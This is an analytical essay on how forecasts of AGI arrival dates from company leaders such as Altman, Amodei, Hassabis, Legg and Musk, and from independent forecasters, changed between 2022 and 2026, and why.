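On 29 September 2026, an executive order directed US federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The legal definition of AI stayed the same, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter. A US official who now talks about "Super Intelligence" may therefore mean any AI system, including a chatbot. The order gives no date for AGI.

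### Where the official evidence comes from

Only AISI relied mainly on its own tests. The other documents and statements depend on published research, outside forecasts or company leaders.

| Document or statement | Treatment of rapid progress | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| GO-Science, 2023 | Possibility | Interviews and outside surveys |
| International report, May 2024 | Possibility | Published research |
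| US-China Commission, November 2024 | Recommends a race, with no probability or date | None given in the recommendation |
| International report, January 2025 | Possibility | Published research and OpenAI's results |
| Von der Leyen, May 2025 | Date: 2026 | Company leaders |
| AISI, December 2025 | Possibility | Its own tests |
| International report, February 2026 | Probability: 8% or 20% for a threefold speed-up | Outside forecasts and METR's tests |
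| OECD, 2026 | Possibility | Published research and expert judgement |
| GO-Science, 2026 | Possibility | Outside tests, published research and workshops |

Some people also contributed to more than one of these forecasts and reports. Tamay Besiroglu, who expected AGI in 2045 or later, helped write the 2024 international report, and Paul Christiano was a senior adviser. Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, helped write the 2026 edition, and Eli Lifland commented on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reviewed it. For its 2026 scenarios, GO-Science took advice from Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Hamish Hobbs, the OECD study's lead author.

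Consulting these people makes government reports better informed. It also means that when a report and the AI Futures Project both describe rapid progress by 2030 as a serious possibility, those are not two independent opinions.

In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reported a survey of 350 foreign policy specialists about the world in 2035. It found that 46% expected only a few companies or countries to be able to build the most advanced AI and 54% expected dozens, with few choosing anything in between. CFR thinks the split probably reflects disagreement about whether bigger models and more computing power will keep producing better AI. It published no AGI dates from the survey.

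## How company leaders' dates and definitions changed

The European Commission took its 2026 date from company leaders, but the leaders' dates have changed a good deal since 2023. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, expect AGI sooner than they did a year ago. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has postponed his date whenever it came close. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has kept roughly the same dates while describing a far more capable machine. Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his definition of AGI so often that his dates can hardly be compared with one another.

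### Two ways to lower the bar

A leader can make AGI easier to reach by defining it to require fewer kinds of ability or a lower level of ability. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, takes this distinction from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas thinks generality is what counts, and he and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived. Many other people now use "AGI" to mean something both general and superhuman.

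An earlier date almost certainly reflects a new belief about AI if the target has also become harder, but it may not if the target has become easier.

### Altman's six targets

OpenAI has used two definitions of AGI. Its charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hanna and Bender, *The Myth of AGI*, 2025). The company has also used "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". The second definition is easier to meet, or at least to claim to have met, because a company could argue from test scores alone that a model is "generally smarter". The charter's definition requires AI to work without supervision and outperform people across most of the economy, which includes a great deal of physical work.

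Altman's own dates cover other targets again:

| When | What Altman described | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI that exceeds expert skill in most domains | Conceivably by 2033 | Starting point |
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", or about 2030 to 2032 | Definition changed |
| Late 2024 | AGI | Possibly 2025 | Definition changed |
| January 2025 | AGI | Probably before January 2029 | Later |
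| October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Definition changed |
| August 2026 | An internal system one could call AGI | End of 2026 | Earlier |

The first date comes from a post Altman wrote with two co-founders, and the second from his essay *The Intelligence Age*. He gave the third in a video interview, which Goldman (2025) reports in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*. The fourth comes from his remark to Bloomberg, quoted in TIME, that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term.

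Altman's AGI date moved from 2033 to 2025, but he lowered the bar for AGI in between, so the two dates are not directly comparable. In December 2024 he predicted that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". He expected a long period of further progress between AGI and superintelligence, and he associated many of the safety concerns with superintelligence. Heath, writing in The Verge, took this as an attempt to lower expectations.

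*OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'* points out that Altman's "superintelligence" sounds much like OpenAI's old description of AGI. If so, his 2033 date should be compared with his later forecast of superintelligence by 2030 to 2032, which is one to three years earlier. He presented both dates only as possibilities.

### The softening of 2025

Altman began 2025 by writing that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". Two weeks later, when rumours spread on X that it had already done so, he told people to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). He was already calling AGI "a very sloppy term". According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said that for each of the five levels OpenAI uses to measure its progress, one could find people who would call it AGI.

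Altman made a bigger retreat in August, just after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a mixed reception. When CNBC asked him about the new model and AGI, he said AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). He said this was because rapid advances had made the concept harder to define. Goldman found that much of Silicon Valley had gone quiet about AGI by then.

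Altman gave no later date, though. Fortune (2025) reported that in September he told the German newspaper Die Welt he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people can't. That presumably means he puts the chance of such models by then at around 90%, which fits a median well before 2030 and is consistent with what he said in January. Altman mainly stopped using the word "AGI", whereas the independent forecasters who pushed their dates back in 2025 published new numbers.

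Sam Altman soon started using the term "AGI" again. In December 2025 he suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", according to Windows Central. He then told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks.

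By July 2026 Altman considered AGI "very close" and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 near the threshold, according to 龙's Chinese-language article *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* ("Altman reviews OpenAI's hardest year"). In August he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that could be called AGI by the end of the year. Within nine months he had described AGI as possibly already reached, then nearly built, then several breakthroughs away, then four months away. AI progressed quickly during that time, but progress alone can't explain why AGI moved further away in his descriptions before it moved closer again.

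On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). Days earlier, Altman called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), an automated blog and so a weak source.

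Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, compares Brockman's claim with the "generally smarter than humans" definition, the easier of OpenAI's two. To meet the charter's definition, Astra would have to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Fried notes that nobody yet knew how reliably it could do advanced tasks outside demonstrations. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. When reporters asked Brockman if this was a formal declaration, he said AGI had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

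### A goal with a month attached

OpenAI has been much more specific about automating its own research. In October 2025 Altman announced internal goals of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He said the company "may totally fail at this goal", so March 2028 is a target and may not be his median forecast.

An automated researcher is probably easier to build than AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because research is one occupation and the charter's definition covers most of the economy. The automated researcher should therefore come first, and reporting its date, March 2028, as OpenAI's AGI date would overstate how soon the company expected AGI. Not everyone would agree that research is easier, since AI Impacts' respondents most often named computer and mathematical jobs as among the last that AI would automate.

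The first deadline has passed. In August 2026, slightly ahead of schedule, Altman said that Astra had reached intern level, according to the Japanese report *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026) ("OpenAI CEO Altman expects an internal system 'one can call AGI' by year-end"). But there is no agreed test for an AI intern, and Altman was assessing his own company's work.

### Amodei's "powerful AI"

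Amodei's 2023 target was a model that would seem like a well-educated person for an hour. In October 2024, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he set aside the term AGI in favour of "powerful AI", which has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use everything available to a person who works at a computer, and can direct robots or laboratory equipment that way.
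- It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It can run as millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Meeting that definition is far harder than holding a good conversation, so the change should have pushed his date later. The requirement for millions of copies adds less difficulty than it seems to, since a company that had trained such a model would already own the chips to run many copies. Powerful AI is easier to achieve in one respect than the machines in AI Impacts' surveys, because it needs no body and so could arrive while people were still better at most physical work.

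| When | Target | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Seems well educated for an hour | 2025 to 2026 | Starting point |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026 | Definition changed, much harder |
| January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to 2028 | Definition changed |
| March 2025 | Powerful AI, in Anthropic's official forecast | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Roughly held since October 2024 |
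| January 2026 | Powerful AI | As little as one to two years, or 2027 to 2028 | Up to a year later |
| February 2026 | A country of geniuses | About 50% within one to three years, or 2027 to 2029 | Held, with a probability added |

Kanchwala quotes the January 2025 wording, from Davos, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The two 2026 entries come from Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and his second interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

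Between 2023 and 2024, Amodei began forecasting a much more capable system, but the date hardly moved. He may have come to expect much faster progress, or he may have always thought this system would soon follow the less capable one. He gave no date for higher thresholds in 2023, so nobody can measure any change in his expectations.

FutureSearch lists Amodei among the forecasters who moved later during 2025, but gives no figure or source for him. It also concedes that the common definition is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the people it covers. Amodei's own statements partly support the claim. In March 2025 Anthropic forecast late 2026 or early 2027, and by January 2026 his earliest date was 2027, which is up to a year later. But he didn't move at all if the starting point is his remark at Davos in January 2025, which gives 2027 to 2028.

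None of Amodei's 2025 statements gave a median, and an "as early as" date has to move once it gets close. In January 2026, in a World Economic Forum conversation with Hassabis called *The Day After AGI*, he said that his forecast of 2026 or 2027 wouldn't turn out to be far off. A small delay in his forecast is therefore plausible, but any delay was much smaller than the three years added to the strict Metaculus date during 2025.

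Amodei's current date is less clear. In October 2026, 程 (2026) still gave his forecast as 2026 to 2027 in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* ("Hassabis changes his tune on AGI"), but didn't say when Amodei had last named those years. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research, but that is a different milestone from powerful AI.

### Hassabis from five to ten years to two to three

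Hassabis gives waits, and they have to become calendar dates before anyone can compare them.

| When | Wait | Calendar dates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | A few years, maybe within a decade | 2026 to 2033 | Starting point |
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Narrower range |
| June 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Later |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | Late 2030 to late 2035 | Wait held, so dates slipped six months |
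| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 | Earlier |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 | Earlier |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 | Earlier |

*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), traces the three statements from 2026. In the last, an interview with the Wall Street Journal, Hassabis said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Between June 2025 and October 2026, the earliest date in his AGI forecast moved about a year and a half earlier, and the latest date moved almost six years earlier.

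His doubts don't seem to have faded steadily, because in January 2025 he had already told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI was "probably three to five years away". His range has moved by about a year at most since then. Kanchwala also notes that news outlets disagree about what he said in early 2026, with some reporting that he gave longer timelines at Davos and at a February summit in India. He may have changed his mind twice, or he may choose a range each time he is asked. Still, the change since June 2025 is too large to be explained by rounding.

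A looser definition can't explain Hassabis's earlier date either, because his definition of AGI has stayed the same or become more demanding. He has long asked for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, he used this definition when he gave his five-to-ten-year forecast in an interview with Axios. In 2026 he added what he calls the Einstein Test, in which an AI learns only what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and has to make the discovery itself. In Kanchwala's version, the AI gets knowledge up to 1911 and has to come up with general relativity. In 程's, it gets knowledge from before 1901 and has to produce Einstein's 1905 papers. Either test is harder than most definitions of AGI.

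Hassabis has said little about why he changed his date. 澎湃新闻 links the new date partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, but doesn't quote him making that connection. Isomorphic hadn't yet begun its first human trial, so its work was weak evidence for AGI by 2029. In April, Hassabis had described computing power as the main bottleneck.

### Legg's 2028, held for 15 years

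Legg has the longest public record of the five. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, as a lognormal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In December 2025 he again gave roughly even odds for 2028, but this time for "minimal AGI". On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

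Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. Legg distinguishes it from full AGI, which could also match exceptional people, such as those who invent theories in physics or write great symphonies. Minimal AGI is a much easier standard to meet than Amodei's powerful AI or Hassabis's Einstein Test, which helps explain why Legg's date comes before Hassabis's. But it is close to what Legg meant by AGI in 2023, so the new name probably did little to change his own date.

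Repeating a date for 15 years isn't the same as never changing one's mind. In a lognormal distribution, if ln *t* has mean μ and variance σ², then

mode = *e*^(μ − σ²), median = *e*^μ, mean = *e*^(μ + σ²/2)

Counting from the start of 2012, Legg's mode was 13 years away and his mean 16. These give σ² ≈ 0.14 and a median of 14.9 years, or late 2026. Let *F*(*t*) be the chance of AGI within *t* years on this curve. By October 2023, 11.8 years had passed without AGI, so a forecaster who had learned nothing else would have given this chance of AGI by the end of 2028:

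(*F*(17) − *F*(11.8)) / (1 − *F*(11.8)) = (0.64 − 0.26) / 0.74 ≈ 51%

That is almost exactly what Legg said. By late November 2026 the same curve gives this chance of AGI before 2028:

(*F*(16) − *F*(14.9)) / (1 − *F*(14.9)) = (0.574 − 0.498) / 0.502 ≈ 15%

Legg gave a probability of 65%, and the year he names is still 2028. If his definition has stayed much the same, the progress of the last three years raised his estimate by about 50 percentage points over what his old forecast implied. The exact increase depends on how literally he meant the curve in that forecast.

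### Musk's rolling deadline

Musk has used nearly the same standard throughout, AI that is smarter than any single person. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he expected it in five or six years, which meant 2028 or 2029. In spring 2024 he moved his forecast to the end of 2025. In January 2025, TIME gave his forecast as 2026, and 程 reports that he now expects AI to overtake the smartest people in 2026 or 2027.

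AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 2025 prediction as missed. Since 2024, Musk has moved his date one to two years later, and it has stayed about one to two years away. His one large change of mind came between July 2023 and spring 2024, when he moved his date about three years earlier. He made each later change as the deadline approached, and none required him to become more pessimistic about how fast progress would be from then on.

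### Who gains from an early date

Critics attribute these early dates to the companies' financial interests. Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the companies trying to build it, and that talk of AGI helps their leaders raise private investment and public money. An investor who believes AGI is two years away has a reason to pay for data centers now.

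OpenAI's contracts gave it a more specific motive to lower its bar for AGI. Its 2023 deals tied it exclusively to Microsoft until it declared AGI, and *OpenAI's Sam Altman says 'we know how to build AGI'* suggests that a lower bar could have freed it sooner. But Microsoft reportedly had its own threshold, a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits, which OpenAI couldn't have met just by loosening its definition. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, he could say that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract, so this motive can't explain his claim.

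On 30 August, four days before the Astra launch, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 suggested another motive. Its article *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) ("Altman's last battle: AGI in four months") argued that Altman had to deliver AGI before OpenAI's stock-market listing in 2027. Siegler thinks that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI loses nothing by using it. Brockman's timing fits this account, but a company that had just finished its strongest model would probably have chosen the same week anyway. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said on an earnings call in August that AI had already reached AGI for many tasks.

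Company leaders don't always benefit from making AGI sound close and momentous. An early date may appeal to investors but alarm regulators. In December 2024, Altman said AGI would come soon and matter less than people thought, which could reassure both groups. After GPT-5's release, he had reason to play down the term altogether.

Hassabis's dates only partly fit the critics' argument that financial incentives shape leaders' forecasts. Alphabet pays for DeepMind, so he has had less need to impress outside investors, and for most of 2025 his dates were later than Altman's, Amodei's and Musk's. Either the incentive argument or his stricter definition of AGI could explain this. But his dates then moved earlier, and 程 reports that by October he had handed over the daily running of DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. A growing need for money doesn't easily explain the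 earlier dates.

A constant incentive also can't explain why a leader's date changed, because it biases the earlier and later forecasts equally, as steady non-response does in surveys. Growing pressure to raise money could change the date, and that pressure may grow before a stock market listing. Recent statements from OpenAI and Anthropic therefore deserve more suspicion on this ground than Hassabis's or Legg's.

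Legg's 2028 forecast is the best reply to the charge that company leaders choose their dates to please investors. He says he formed his view around 2001, after reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil, about nine years before DeepMind existed. Even in 2010, claiming that AGI was near did little to attract money. Hassabis recalls that venture capitalists were "quite confused" when he pitched DeepMind to them that year with a plan to "solve intelligence", according to McDowell (2026).

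This shows that Legg was sincere, not that he was right, and it is little evidence about Musk or Altman. Todd found that leaders' short-term forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, which is some reassurance about the group. Legg's case also suggests why leaders' dates would be early even if none of them exaggerated. People who expected AGI within their working lives had the strongest reason to found companies to build it.

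## Who moved toward whom, and on what evidence

Independent forecasters account for most of the change in AGI forecasts since 2022. Most of them now expect AGI sooner than they did before, while most company leaders' dates have moved by no more than a few years. This table shows the later end of any range, and a minus sign means the date moved earlier.

| Who | What they were forecasting | Date given in 2022 or 2023 | Latest date | Change in years | Main evidence cited |
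|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task (HLMI) | 2060 | 2047 (October 2023) | −13 | None collected |
| Metaculus crowd | A system that passes a fixed four-part test | 2040 | April 2030 | −10 | New models, other forecasters' updates |
| Superforecasters | A similar test, then AI that beats strong professionals at office work | 2060 | About 2054 | −6, with a harder definition | None singled out |
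| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | The same two definitions | 2046 | About 2057 | +11, with a harder definition and different people | None singled out |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, then TED-AI | 2027 | Mid-2029 (April 2026), earlier since | +2 or less | METR's time horizons and its review of Anthropic |
| Ege Erdil | AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, then full automation | 2063 | 2040 | −23 | Nvidia's revenue, computing power |
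| Demis Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2033 | Late 2029 | −3 | Little stated |
| Dario Amodei | A model that seems educated for an hour, then a "country of geniuses" | 2026 | 2029 | +3, with a much harder definition | None given with the date |
| Sam Altman | AI with more than expert skill in most fields, then a system one could call AGI | 2033 | End of 2026 | −7, with a looser definition | OpenAI's own models |
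| Shane Legg | AGI, then "minimal AGI" | 2028 | Before 2028 | −1 at most | Ray Kurzweil's work, originally |
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any single person | 2029 | 2027 | −2 | None given |

Only the AI researchers, the Metaculus crowd, Hassabis and Musk kept nearly the same definition throughout. All four moved their forecasts earlier. The two independent groups, the researchers and the Metaculus crowd, made the largest changes, but they also started with later dates. Someone who had forecast 2033 could not have moved that date 13 years earlier.

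### A gap that closed and one that stayed wide

Hassabis hasn't loosened his definition of AGI, so his dates are the most useful executive dates for the gap formula, *G* = *I* − *E*. Here they are set against two independent medians, in decimal years:

| | Metaculus crowd and Hassabis | Superforecasters and Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| First gap | 2040 − 2033 = 7 | 2060 − 2033 = 27 |
| Latest gap | 2030.3 − 2029.8 = 0.5 | 2054 − 2031 = 23 |
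| Change in the independent date | −9.7 | −6 |
| Change in Hassabis's date | −3.2 | −2 |
| Change in the gap | −9.7 + 3.2 = −6.5 | −6 + 2 = −4 |

Superforecasters last gave a date in spring 2026, so their column uses what Hassabis said that April.

In both pairs, the gap narrowed because the independents' forecasts moved toward Hassabis's about three times as far as his moved away from theirs.

How much Hassabis contributed to narrowing the gap between his forecast and the crowd's depends on which end of his range goes into the formula. The near end moved later, from 2026 to late 2028. Measured from that end, the gap fell from 14 years to 1.5, and his move accounted for about a fifth of the change.

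The starting date matters even more. The crowd's forecast of 2040 dates from November 2022, six months before Hassabis spoke. By spring 2023 the crowd's date was already October 2031, which was within his range, so the two agreed. Since then, the far end of Hassabis's range has moved about three years earlier, while the crowd's date has moved only a year and a half earlier.

Under their first, easier definition, the superforecasters would now be closer to Hassabis, though probably not by enough to close the 23-year gap. But he called AGI "very likely" within five years, which is stronger than even odds, so his median should be earlier than 2031 and the true gap wider. The gap between him and the institute's experts grew from 13 years to 26, though the new question and the new panel could account for the whole increase.

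Some of the disagreement is about timing more than wording. Anthropic officially forecast "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research specified what such a system would have to do, so that anyone could check the forecast, and gave it about a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027.

### The order of the moves

FutureSearch tracks 13 people, its own forecast and the Metaculus crowd. It includes forecasts whose definition of AGI is close to AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people.

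| Period | Direction of the changes | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Mostly earlier | A few, including Tamay Besiroglu |
| During 2025 | Mostly later, including Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus crowd | Benjamin Todd moved earlier |
| January to April 2026 | Earlier for everyone who updated | None |

The tracker rounds every forecast to one of four points in time, so it can't show who moved first within a period. It can still help test four explanations for the changes, because each implies a different pattern.

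People who watched the same results generally changed their forecasts at about the same time, to earlier dates after impressive results and to later dates after disappointing ones. This is what we would expect if new results drove the changes.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) explains in detail why Greenblatt moved to a later forecast. Greenblatt had thought that models might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. The horizon grew faster than before, doubling about every 135 days compared with 185 in 2024, but progress still fell short of what Greenblatt had considered plausible. There was no big jump, even though companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4. The post, which Redwood Research also published, concluded that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably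 take a breakthrough large enough to break the trend.

At the end of January 2026, METR revised its time horizon estimates. The old estimates implied that time horizons grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, and *METR Time Horizons* put the new figure at ten. Greenblatt also moved his forecast earlier. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that on software tasks whose results are easy to check, AI's 50% time horizon was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. Greenblatt had expected it to be about four times as long.

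Some of the agreement in 2025 was a coincidence, however. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later mainly because it corrected its own model, and no development in AI that year forced the correction.

**Deference.** Independents may also have moved because they trust company leaders. If so, they would cite the leaders and keep their forecasts unchanged when the leaders did. In 2025 Altman gave no later date and Amodei moved his later by a year at most, while the strict Metaculus date moved three years later and Kokotajlo's about two. Kokotajlo and colleagues begin *AI 2027* by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, but they still moved their own forecasts later over the following months.

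In the LEAP panel's first results, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the median expert expected significantly less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did.

In one clear case, forecasters deferred mildly to company researchers. When the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier in April 2026, one reason Kokotajlo and colleagues gave was that some company researchers they respect kept saying automated AI research was coming soon, and were "doubling down" in private as well as in public. They gave this little weight, since many other researchers expect a longer wait, but argued that it deserved some because if nobody at the companies thought an Automated Coder (AC) possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

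The argument is sound, but the effect should be small. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance of an AC by 2029. If it is coming, some company researchers will almost certainly be predicting it, say with 99% probability. If it isn't, some will probably be predicting it anyway, say with 80%. Hearing them should raise the forecast to

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 55%

Complete silence from the companies would cut it to about 5%. Confident insiders are so common that finding some tells a forecaster very little.

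In November 2026 several people moved their dates only after METR had looked inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz asked why they had needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their pace. The delay is evidence against deference to the companies, because people who trusted them would have moved months earlier. They also had good reason to wait for an outside check, since a company with shares to sell might describe rapid progress whether or not it was happening. And Anthropic's own public risk report in August had given a lower figure than METR did, so believing the official numbers wouldn't have been enough.

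Timing alone can't fully show whether people who changed their forecasts deferred to others or responded to the same evidence. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists updates by independent forecasters and statements by Anthropic and OpenAI among its sources. Someone who reads them all in the same month may not know which one changed their mind.

**Changed definitions.** Rewording doesn't explain all the changes. The Metaculus criteria have been the same since 2020 and AI Impacts' HLMI question barely changed, yet their dates moved by ten and 13 years. Definitions matter much more for the company leaders. A looser target could account for most of the seven-year shift in Altman's date, and a harder one hides how far Amodei's expectations have moved. The new wording probably also hides part of the change among the superforecasters.

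**Changed respondents.** If the averages moved only because different people answered, each person's forecast would stay about the same. But Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and Erdil all changed their own dates. New respondents could well explain the change among the institute's experts. They are harder to rule out for AI researchers than the matching survey dates suggest, because only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, as Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

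Shared evidence therefore explains the forecast changes better than anything else, at least for the individuals who published their reasons. Hardly anyone recorded their reasons for the big early changes on Metaculus and among researchers.

### Why predictable moves suggest slow updating

FutureSearch warns in its tracker that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way they will change their minds, because anyone who can predict a change should make it now.

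The reason is that today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities a forecaster expects to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance. They think there is a 70% chance that next year's models will impress them and raise this to 50%, and a 30% chance that the models will disappoint them and lower it to 30%. The average is

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 30% = 44%

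so they should already be saying 44%. To justify 40%, a disappointing year would have to cut their forecast to about 17%.

So a forecaster can expect to move their forecast earlier most of the time without making a mistake, if the rarer moves later would be much bigger. The rule applies strictly to probabilities, not to median dates. Each month without AGI removes the earliest part of a forecast, which pushes the median slightly later even if nothing surprising happens. Small, predictable moves later are therefore harmless, but a predictable move earlier is harder to excuse.

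The tracker alone is weak evidence of slow updating. Its forecasters reversed direction twice, whereas people who were merely slow to update would have kept moving their forecasts earlier throughout 2025. The tracker's forecasters also react to the same news, so a dozen moves in one direction may reflect little more than one surprising event.

Repeated errors by the same person are better evidence. In mid-January 2026, when the best model's 50% time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6, a new model, had an estimated horizon of around 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered her forecast much too conservative, with ten months of the year left.

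Todd says this kind of error came from hedging. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend, so Todd's forecasts often landed halfway between the two. That was sensible at the time, but the faster trend continued and the forecasts were too slow. Todd also misread low benchmark scores. Going from 2% to 4% on a hard test looks like almost nothing, but it can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are a doubling.

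AI researchers may have had a cruder habit, which Alexander discusses as "Platt's law", the half-joking observation that forecasts put transformative AI about 30 years away no matter when people make them. Someone who always says "30 years" learns nothing from the passage of time. Between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, the typical date for a specific milestone moved three years later, whereas it would have moved six if researchers had kept predicting the same wait.

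### How past forecasts turned out

Whether forecasters were right to move depends partly on how well each group had done before. Todd, whose October 2026 review found superforecasters and the public slowest, experts also too slow and company leaders slightly too fast, gives these figures:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
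| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

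Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than Todd did. But Todd's median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high, and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

The time-horizon forecast went wrong because AI improved faster than respondents expected. When LEAP's spring survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

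Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 takes 1.2 doublings, or about one every seven months over the eight and a half months to the end of December. That rate was METR's old estimate. With a doubling every four months, the forecast would have been about 6.5 hours, close to the six hours Todd gave. The panel hadn't accounted for a change in the trend that METR had published in January.

By then the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Compared with the experts, they expected slightly more progress in 2026 and expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner. Todd's ranking may therefore fit the 2025 forecasts better than the current ones.

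AI researchers' biggest known forecasting miss comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, AI seems to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although formally validating the result could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

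Hardly anyone else forecast this well. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Researchers' earlier record was mixed. When Alexander graded the 2016 survey's milestones, six had come later than the median forecast and six earlier. The 2022 survey's forecasts were far worse. Nine milestones had already arrived earlier than forecast and none later, and eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% ranges. ChatGPT met five of them about three months after the survey ended, though the researchers had expected them to take four to ten years.

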